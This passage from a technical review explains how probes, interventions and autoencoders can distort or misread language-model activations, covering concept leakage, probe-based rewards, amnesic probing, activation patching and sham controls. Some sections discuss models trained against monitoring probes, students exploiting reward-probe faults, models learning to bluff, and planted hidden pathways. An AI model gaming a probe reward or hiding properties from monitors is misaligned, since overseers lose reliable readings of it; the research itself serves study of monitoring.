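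In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), Nielsen and colleagues trained a model to recognise 33 kinds of bird and to encode a visible attribute, such as crest colour, in a form that a linear classifier could read. They then trained student models to imitate the first model's predictions.

| Model | Correct bird | Correct attribute, read by a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
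| Original | 91% | 92% |
| Students trained to match probabilities (KL) | 93% | 6% |
| Students trained to match logits, absolute differences | 92% | 75% |
| Students trained to match logits, squared differences | 92% | 72% |

With 33 possible attributes, random guessing would be right 3% of the time. The students trained with KL matched the original's accuracy on birds but lost nearly all the attribute information that a linear probe could read.

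Adapters probably cause smaller changes than this. They start from the original model, whereas the students had to learn their own representations. Nielsen and colleagues also haven't tested their results on large language models and consider only the last activation before the output. At an earlier layer the guarantee is even weaker, because later layers can ignore or cancel a change. In the toy calculation, for example, a full shift along the free direction leaves the KL divergence at exactly zero.

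A researcher who cares about activations therefore has to measure them. They can run the same texts through the original and adapted models and calculate the relative difference between the activations at the layer the probe reads. They can also apply the original linear probe to both sets of activations and compare its scores.

### Auxiliary heads

Some networks are designed so that an attached classifier influences their training. The image classifier Inception v3 has an auxiliary head, an additional classifier partway through the network whose error helps train the layers before it. The head works like a probe without the stop-gradient, and engineers can discard it after training.

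Alain and Bengio used probes to test whether the auxiliary head was "leading training", meaning that it classified images better than the main output early in training. They found that it did, but only slightly.

The auxiliary head predicts the same 1,000 categories as the main output, so it probably pulls the activations in a direction that also suits the main task. In the toy calculation, t would be close to h0, so even a large λ would cause only a small shift. A head trained on an unrelated property, such as the lighting in the picture, could cause a much larger shift.

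Even when the gradient from an attached classifier helps the network, it affects what later probes read. Alain and Bengio found that probes improved steadily with depth in ResNet-50, and could attribute this to ordinary training. They found the same improvement in Inception v3, but its auxiliary head had directly trained the layers before it to support a classifier, so some of the separability may come from the head. Measuring how much would require retraining the network without the head.

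Alain and Bengio also suggested the reverse, training a model so that linear classifiers can't use certain layers. They pointed out that such probes would no longer be "non-invasive".

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has the readout built into it. It first predicts human-labelled concepts, such as a bird's features, and then predicts the answer, such as the species, from them. A person can look at the predicted concepts to see what the answer is based on, and correct any that are wrong.

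Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train one.

- In independent training, the concept predictor and the final classifier each learn from the true labels, without any contact between them.
- In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first. The final classifier then learns from its predictions.
- In joint training, both learn at once, and the model minimises λ × concept loss + task loss.

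Joint training adjusts the concept predictions to reduce error on the final answer, which can move them away from what the concept labels mean. Here λ is the weight on the concept labels, so a larger λ makes the readout more faithful. At λ = 0, the labels have no effect and the model is an ordinary classifier.

The result is usually called leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as a predicted concept having more mutual information with the answer than the true concept has.

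In one of Parisini and colleagues' examples, the answer is yes if either of two concepts is present. When the first concept is absent, a leaky model might give it a value of, say, 0.1 if the answer is no and 0.4 if the answer is yes. Both values round to "absent", so the concept prediction counts as correct, but the final classifier can get the answer from this one number without using the second concept. When Parisini and colleagues trained such a model with λ = 0.01, the values for the first concept were distributed more like the answers than like the concept.

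Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues compared two models on images of simple 3D shapes, one trained with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both predicted the concepts and answers perfectly, but the model with the lower λ leaked more and scored much worse on how well it responded when people replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones.

Increasing λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and above about 10 the models learned the task poorly or leaked more again. In 14 of 15 comparisons, leakage was also worse when the labelled concepts weren't sufficient to determine the answer. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the biopsy concepts covers this. The model may then encode signs of spread in its value for another concept,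 such as tumour grade, and a doctor who corrects the grade would change the recommendation for the wrong reason.

Leakage can occur without loading. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports it in sequential training, where the concept predictor is fixed before the final classifier starts to learn. The final classifier learned to tell whether a number was odd or even from the probabilities of two concepts unrelated to the answer. It could do this because a probability such as 0.37 carries more information about the input than a plain yes or no. A stop-gradient between the two parts would not have helped, because the task's error never reached the concept predictor.

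Designers can rule out both kinds of leakage by using independent training and rounding each concept to yes or no before passing it to the final classifier. Parisini and colleagues call these hard models and found no significant leakage in them. Hard models are often less accurate, however. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that restricting the final classifier to the concepts can make it substantially worse at the task. That is a fair argument for letting extra information through when accuracy matters most, but people can then no longer assume that a concept's value reflects only that concept.

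Leakage also depends on how the final classifier uses the concept predictions. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concepts. A model that relies on their meaning should then do no better than guessing, which is 10% accuracy on a set of images with ten classes. An older type of model leaked strongly because its final classifier uses information about the answer contained in continuous concept activations. The paper's own type showed no sign of leakage. Its final classifier gives an answer for each possible set of concept values, and the model averages these answers, weighting each by the predicted probability of its set.

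### Probes as rewards

A probe's score can also change a model's weights through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several texts and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. If the reward comes from a probe, a stop-gradient on the activations doesn't prevent this, because the score still determines which texts become more likely.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, used probes in this way to reduce false statements by Gemma-3-12B. The student, which is the model being trained, starts as a copy of the original Gemma.

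1. The student writes a long answer, and two monitoring probes pick out claims that are probably false.
2. For each of these claims, the student chooses to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a short text doing so.
3. The original Gemma, with its weights frozen, processes this text. A probe on the frozen model's activations estimates whether the retraction or correction is a good one.
4. The student receives this estimate as part of its reward. The frozen model also rates whether the text is legible and on topic.

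During training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the model rather than the student. The frozen model's activations for any given text stay the same throughout training, so the reward can't distort them. The student can still exploit faults in the probe, a form of instrument bias, by writing texts that the probe wrongly scores as good corrections. Prasad and colleagues found that the student learned the intended behaviour instead, but they accept that this could change with more training.

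The complete system reduced false statements by 58%. Most of the reduction came from inserting corrections into the answer as the student wrote it, which also made the rest of the answer more accurate. Without any corrections, the student's answers had 10% fewer false statements than the original model's. The two models made about the same number of claims per answer (63.4 for the student and 63.6 for the original), so the student's improvement didn't come from making fewer claims. On ten standard benchmarks, the only change of more than one point was a fall on MMLU, from 69.2% to 67.2%.

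After training, Prasad and colleagues switched the probes to the student's own activations, which saves running a second model. To check whether the reward probes still worked there, they had the probes choose the best of 32 corrections, using either the student's activations or the frozen model's. The chosen texts fixed or retracted essentially the same share of false claims either way. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single training run. It also tests only whether the probes choose equally good texts, so the activations may still have changed a good deal.

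### Preventing and measuring the effect

A stop-gradient completely prevents loading if the probe can affect the model's weights only through backpropagation. To check that the stop-gradient works, a researcher can run one training step with the probe and one without, starting from the same weights and using the same data and random numbers. Both steps should produce identical model weights.

One way to fail this test is to let the training software limit the combined length of the model's and the probe's gradients. Suppose the model's gradient has a length of 4, the probe's has a length of 3, and the limit is 1. Without the probe, the software would shrink the model's gradient to a quarter of its length. With the probe, the combined length is √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the software shrinks both gradients to a fifth of their length, and the model's step is 20% smaller. Giving the probe its own optimiser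 and its own limit avoids this.

A frozen copy also works for rewards, as Prasad and colleagues' experiment shows. It uses extra memory and computation, and it changes what the probe measures. The probe reads how the original model represents the text, so it can't show whether the student now represents something differently.

After a model has been trained with a probe attached, a new probe can show whether the property is still readable. If training penalised the model when the old probe detected the property, a low score from that probe could mean that the property is gone or only that the probe no longer detects it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that new linear probes worked almost as well on the trained models as on the originals. But a new probe reads only the current activations, so it will also detect a property that the earlier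 probe put there, just as a second voltmeter would show the voltage already lowered by the first.

Finding out what the probe changed requires another training run with λ, the weight on the probe's score in the loss, set to 0 and everything else the same. Wehner and Fritz (2025) included such a run in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*. They trained the small language model Gemma-3-1B on toxic internet comments and added a probe's toxicity score to the loss with λ = 1. The probe stayed fixed, but the gradient of its score was used to update the model. They trained one model with a single probe and another with ten. The table gives the AUC of different probes after training.

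| Probes tested | λ = 0 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 0.974 | 0.942–0.958 |
| Fitted before training but not used in it | 0.957 | 0.943–0.947 |
| Fitted afterwards | 0.958 | 0.957–0.973 |

Compared with the run at λ = 0, the AUC of the probes used in training fell by 0.016–0.032, while that of fresh probes barely fell. The added term seems to have shifted the activations slightly, making the training probes less accurate without removing the information. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition only once and describe their results as noisy, so differences this small could be due to chance.

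In another experiment, they trained the model to prefer the less toxic of two answers. When an ordinary text classifier chose the better answer, with no probe involved, new probes trained afterwards had an AUC of 0.770. When a single probe chose it, their AUC was 0.926. Readability therefore fell more without the probe, and someone who had run only the version with the probe might have blamed the probe for the loss.

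Ordinary training doesn't always damage a probe's reading. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) used rewards that did not involve a probe but could teach models to bluff about whether a statement followed from a set of rules. In one group of models that learned to bluff, a linear probe from before the training could still read the right answer. Because the effect of training alone varies, the run at λ = 0 has to use the same task and data as the run with the probe.

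Making λ very small is not a substitute for setting it to zero. Pipeline engineers used to raise a meter's resistance until the reading stopped changing, but lowering λ in the same way can fail badly. In a free direction, a fully trained model gives the same activation at λ = 1, 0.1 and 0.001. The reading looks stable, but in every case the probe has pulled the activation all the way to t.

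## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

Even when a probe correctly reads a property from an undisturbed model, the model may not use that property. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed this with networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Another version had the same number of ordinary sentence pairs. A probe could read tense almost equally well from networks trained on either version. For one type of network, its accuracy was 82.8% and 82.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

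Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance. Ravichander and colleagues also made an artificial task with strings of letters and inserted the letter "c" into a random half of them. The letter was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance.

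A more accurate probe wouldn't show whether the model uses what the probe reads. Suppose two models compute the same activations at some layer, but the next layer's weights use verb tense in one model and ignore it in the other. Every probe on that layer would give the same readings for both. To tell the models apart, a researcher has to change the activations and see what happens to the output. Because this change is deliberate, the error to look for is any disturbance besides the intended one.

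### Predicting activations from properties

A probe's accuracy doesn't show how much a property shapes the activations. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measure this with an encoding probe, which predicts activations from known properties of the input rather than the reverse. They fit a linear regression with all the properties and measure the share of the activations' variance that it leaves unexplained. Then they leave out one property and fit again. If the unexplained share rises from 40% to 48%, for example, that property explains 8 percentage points of the variance that the others don't.

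An ordinary probe on the speech model wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. But leaving speech sounds out of the encoding probe, which predicts the activations from such features, increased the unexplained variance more than leaving out the speaker did. The speaker was easy to read from the activations even though it accounted for little of their variance.

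The encoding probe puts properties on a common scale and separates those that tend to occur together, such as a word and its part of speech. As Shen and colleagues acknowledge, it still can't show whether the model uses a property, because the method is only observational. Later layers may ignore a direction in which the activations vary a lot and rely on one in which they vary little.

### Removing a property

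If a model uses a property, removing it from the activations should make the model worse at its task. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests this in four steps.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the direction that the probe reads. If this direction is a vector w of length 1, the activation h becomes h − (w·h)w, where w·h is the probe's weighted sum. That sum is now zero for every input.
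3. Train a new probe on the result, because other directions may also carry the property. Repeat until the probe does hardly better than always giving the most common label.
4. Pass the edited activations to the rest of the model and compare its outputs with the originals.

Removing any directions from the activations can lower accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. They tested BERT on predicting words from its last activations, which have 768 numbers each. They left the words unmasked in the input, so BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

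| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
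| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

There is clear evidence that BERT uses information about the 12 parts of speech. Removing it lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 3.21 for parts of speech and 0.36 for random directions. Removing information about where phrases start did not lower accuracy, even though the probe identified phrase starts far more accurately than the 59% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

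They also conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but the table only weakly supports this. The procedure removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing random directions was nearly as destructive. They also gave the model the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had removed other information too.

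Random directions are a weak control when the property is correlated with a feature the model does use. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can then pick up both the property and the correlated feature, even if the property's own direction would give 100% accuracy. Training favors a probe that puts the hardest examples further from the boundary between the two answers, and mixing in the correlated feature can do this.

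For example, suppose an activation has one number for a person's profession and one for gender, and the model reads only the profession. Because the two are correlated in the training data, a gender probe learns the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8). Take two people with the same profession but different genders, (1, 2) and (1, −2). Removing the probe's direction turns their activations into (−0.32, 0.24) and (1.6, −1.2). The first number now differs in sign between them, so the removal has made a model that ignored gender depend on it.

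Kumar and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that they had trained not to use the property. Removing the property should have had no effect, but on an artificial text task it eventually reduced accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. On a task about contradictory sentences, the same happened whenever the property and the right answer were correlated. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that these classifiers used the property. Stopping the removal early didn't help. In one case, where the property and the right answer agreed 80% of the time, the classifier depended more on the property when its accuracy began to fall than it had before the removal.

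### Replacing activations with those of another run

A researcher can also replace an activation with one from another input, instead of removing information from it. This method is called activation patching. The model first processes a clean prompt, then a second prompt with a different answer. In a third run, the model processes the second prompt again, but the researcher inserts an activation saved from the clean run. If the output moves back towards the clean answer, the inserted activation influences the output.

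Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, measure the recovery as

1 − (KL divergence of the patched run from the clean run) / (KL divergence of the unpatched run from the clean run)

If patching reduces the divergence from 2 to 0.5, the recovery is 75%. A negative value means patching made the output less like the clean one.

Aswal and colleagues studied models that do part of their reasoning in "latent thoughts", activations that the model feeds back to itself instead of writing text. Other researchers had decoded apparent intermediate steps from these thoughts. Aswal and colleagues found similar patterns in control models without the feedback, so the patterns weren't evidence that the feedback had produced them.

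Whether the thoughts affected the answers depended on the task. When Aswal and colleagues removed them from a model called Coconut, its accuracy hardly changed on a graph-search task (98.0% to 97.8%) but fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. Patching gave consistent results, as inserting clean thoughts restored nothing on graph search but a lot on arithmetic. Both tests are useful because thoughts can influence a model's answers even when it doesn't need them. In a Coconut model with an altered training schedule, removing the thoughts raised arithmetic accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%, yet patching showed that they did influence the answers when present.

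Patching a whole activation transfers everything that differs between the two runs. Researchers can limit this by using prompts that differ in only one respect, such as "king" and "queen", or by transferring only part of the activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) transfers only part. With the model's weights frozen, it learns a new set of axes for the activation, chosen so that swapping the values on a few of them changes the answer as the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

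Partial swaps can produce combinations that never occur naturally. Suppose all natural activations lie within 5 units of the origin, including (5, 0) and (0, 5). Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (5, 5), which is 7.1 units from the origin. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping individual coordinates will eventually produce activations outside the natural distribution for almost any shape of distribution. They also found that three common methods produced activations further from the natural distribution than natural samples were from each other: swapping with DAS, shifting activations by the average difference between two groups, and replacing activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction.

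### Adding a probe's direction

A researcher can also shift the activation h along the probe's direction w, replacing h with h + αw, where α sets the strength. If the output changes as expected, the model may be using the property. If it doesn't, w may be a good direction for reading the property but a poor one for editing it.

Suppose two numbers in an activation are equal in every natural run, and the model uses only the first. A probe that reads the second will be perfectly accurate, but adding to the second number won't change the model's answer. Adding to the first number will change the answer without changing the probe's reading.

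*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) gives a condition for avoiding this when both the probe and the true property are linear functions of the activation. The two must agree before the edit, and the edit must change both by the same amount. If an edit raises the probe's reading by 1 but the true property by only 0.6, a researcher who stops when the reading reaches its target will have changed the property by 40% less than intended. The probe's reading is then a poor measure of the edit's effect, and another measurement has to confirm it.

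Erramilli tested repeated edits on small transformers whose true target was known. In nearly all conditions, the edits moved the activation no further than the largest distance between unedited examples. This is a sensible check on the strength of the edits, but an activation can stay within that distance and still look unnatural if it moves in an unusual direction.

### Measuring side effects

Any intervention method can change the target property too little or other properties too much. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure both problems with validation probes, which they train separately from the probes that guide the intervention. Completeness is how close the validation probe's reading of the target property is to the intended value. Selectivity is how little other properties change, and it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's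 measure of the same name.

For example, BERT has to choose a verb after "the boy with the keys", and the researcher edits the activation to make the subject plural. If the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 80%, completeness is 0.8. The grammatical number of the other noun, "keys", should stay the same. If its probability of being plural falls from 90% to 70%, the change is 0.2 out of a possible 0.9, so the score for leaving other properties unchanged is 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78. The overall reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores, 0.79. An intervention that does nothing gets a perfect second score, but its low completeness keeps the harmonic mean low.

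No method that Canby and colleagues tested on BERT was reliable in every layer. Methods that changed a property to another value were more reliable in all layers than methods that removed it. This supports Kumar and colleagues' criticism of removal, but not a rejection of interventions in general. The more reliable methods also had larger effects on BERT's choice of verb, so an unreliable intervention could make a property look less important than it is.

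A validation probe is trained on natural activations, so its readings may be wrong when an edit pushes an activation outside their usual range. Grant and colleagues point out that such a shift is harmless if later layers ignore it. It becomes a problem if it activates a pathway the model never uses on ordinary inputs. The model can then give the expected answer for the wrong reason, and the researcher will take this as confirmation.

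Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect when an intervention succeeds by activating a normally inactive pathway. They added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed later activations outside their natural range. Liu and Chen could then switch a pathway off to tell whether an intervention's success had depended on it.

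An edited activation's distance from natural ones was a poor sign that the edit had worked through a hidden pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures had AUCs of 0.21–0.46, so edits that worked through a hidden pathway tended to stay closer to natural activations than edits that worked in the normal way. A hidden pathway may need only a small edit, whereas changing the answer in the normal way often takes a larger one.

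Looking at later layers worked better. Liu and Chen restricted each later neuron to the range it has in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This detected wrong-mechanism successes with an AUC of 0.82–1.00 when the pathway had pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC was 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models.

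DAS was especially likely to exploit the planted pathways because it searches for any change that produces the desired answer. On the pronoun task, when a pathway pushed neurons out of range, 81–100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on that pathway. Adding a penalty for unnatural later activations reduced this share on GPT-2 from nearly 100% to less than 5%.

The problem seems less common in models without planted pathways, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended strongly on out-of-range neurons. To see what this figure could miss, Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to the planted cases. It detected 80–94% of those with out-of-range neurons, but at most 2.6% of those with unusual combinations. The low rate in models without planted pathways is therefore good evidence only about the first type. The rate was much higher in Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen prevented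 DAS from using the most obvious directions, with 49 of 154 successes on verb agreement exceeding the threshold.

### Running the model on a reconstruction

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, which researchers hope are easier to interpret than the original numbers. It causes no loading error if it only reads a copy of the activation. But to test whether the model uses one of these directions, researchers often put the autoencoder into the forward pass and run the model on its reconstruction. The model's computation then has to pass through the autoencoder, as a circuit's current has to pass through an ammeter.

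The reconstruction is never perfect, so inserting the autoencoder changes the model even before the researcher edits anything. The rise in the model's next-token loss measures this disturbance. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the autoencoder, and 12 if the researcher replaces the activation with zeros. With loss measured in natural logarithms, the rise of 0.2 means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by 18%. The autoencoder preserves 98% of the difference between 2.0 and 12, but that percentage is high mainly because zeroing the activation is so destructive, so the rise in loss is more informative.

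An experiment that edits one direction in an autoencoder's reconstruction should use a run on the unedited reconstruction as its baseline. Otherwise, the measured effect will include changes caused by the reconstruction itself. Even with this baseline, the experiment measures the edit's effect in a model whose activations the autoencoder has already altered.

The researcher can avoid the initial disturbance by saving the difference between the original activation and its reconstruction, then adding it back. The sum is the original activation, so the model runs as before, apart from rounding, until the researcher edits a direction. However, the saved difference may still contain the property the researcher wants to remove.

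### Shams, matched perturbations and strength

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) combines several controls in an experiment that alters a language model's activations and asks the model whether anything changed. The experiment measures the model's answer, but the same controls suit other interventions.

1. Run the input without any change and save the output as a baseline.
2. Run a sham, which repeats the whole procedure without altering the activation. In a patching experiment, a stricter sham would insert an activation from another run in which the property has the same value, such as another singular subject.
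3. Push the activation in a random direction, with the strength set so that it disturbs the output as much as the real intervention does.
4. Repeat the intervention at several strengths, including some that are too weak to affect the model's accuracy.

Earlier studies usually gave the random push the same length as the real one. Ferrara argues that this makes the real push look special, because a random direction normally does less damage at the same length. Matching the damage is harder than matching the length. The comparison is properly matched only on Qwen2.5-7B, where the divergence from the baseline predictions was 0.231 for the random push and 0.234 for the real one. On Mistral-7B, it was 0.080 for the random push and 0.057 for the real one.

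When a test of use matches two perturbations on some quantity, the outcome it compares must also be a different quantity. If a researcher matches the perturbations on their total effect on the output, they can't use that total to show that one mattered more. They could match on KL divergence and compare how often each perturbation changes a singular verb to a plural one.

Choosing a strength involves a compromise, which Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, expresses as a limit on the error in an estimated effect. With strength ε, and leaving out a term for sampling error, the limit is

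A × ε + τ / ε

Here A reflects how sharply the model's response curves, and τ is the error in the measured change. A strong push takes the model further from the region where its response is roughly proportional to the push. A weak push produces a small change, and dividing it by ε magnifies any error in the measurement. If A is 0.5 and τ is 0.005, the limit is 0.505 at strengths of 1 and 0.01, but only 0.1 at a strength of 0.1. Researchers seldom know A and τ in advance, so they have good reason to try several strengths.

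Ferrara's results for Mistral-7B show why a sham is necessary. The table gives the share of readable answers in which the model reported a change.

| Condition | Reported a change |
|---|---|
| Altered activation | 94.9% |
| Sham | 89.5% |
| Random direction | 100% |
| Separate copy that saw only the text | 82.6% |

The model reported an intervention in 94.9% of altered runs and in 89.5% of sham runs, where nothing was altered, so only 5.4 points could be due to the alteration. For yes-or-no answers, the AUC is 0.5 plus half this difference, or 0.527. In a larger experiment with 3,646 pairs of altered and sham runs, the AUC fell to 0.501, which is almost chance. The random direction led to more reports than the real intervention, but it also disturbed the output more, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the model responds more to one kind of change than another.

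A linear probe distinguished altered from sham runs with 75.0% accuracy using Mistral's activations at the altered layer, and made no errors on 48 test cases using activations from deeper layers. The activations therefore contained the information, but Mistral made almost no use of it in its yes-or-no answers. The test could detect such use, since a version of Qwen2.5-7B that Ferrara had trained to report alterations correctly identified all 100 altered runs and all 100 shams.

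The choice of output also matters. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, so its answers had an AUC of exactly 0.5. But its average stated confidence was 0.86 in sham runs and 0.62 in altered ones, and this confidence distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.647. A researcher who looked only at the answers would have missed the alteration's effect on what the model reported.
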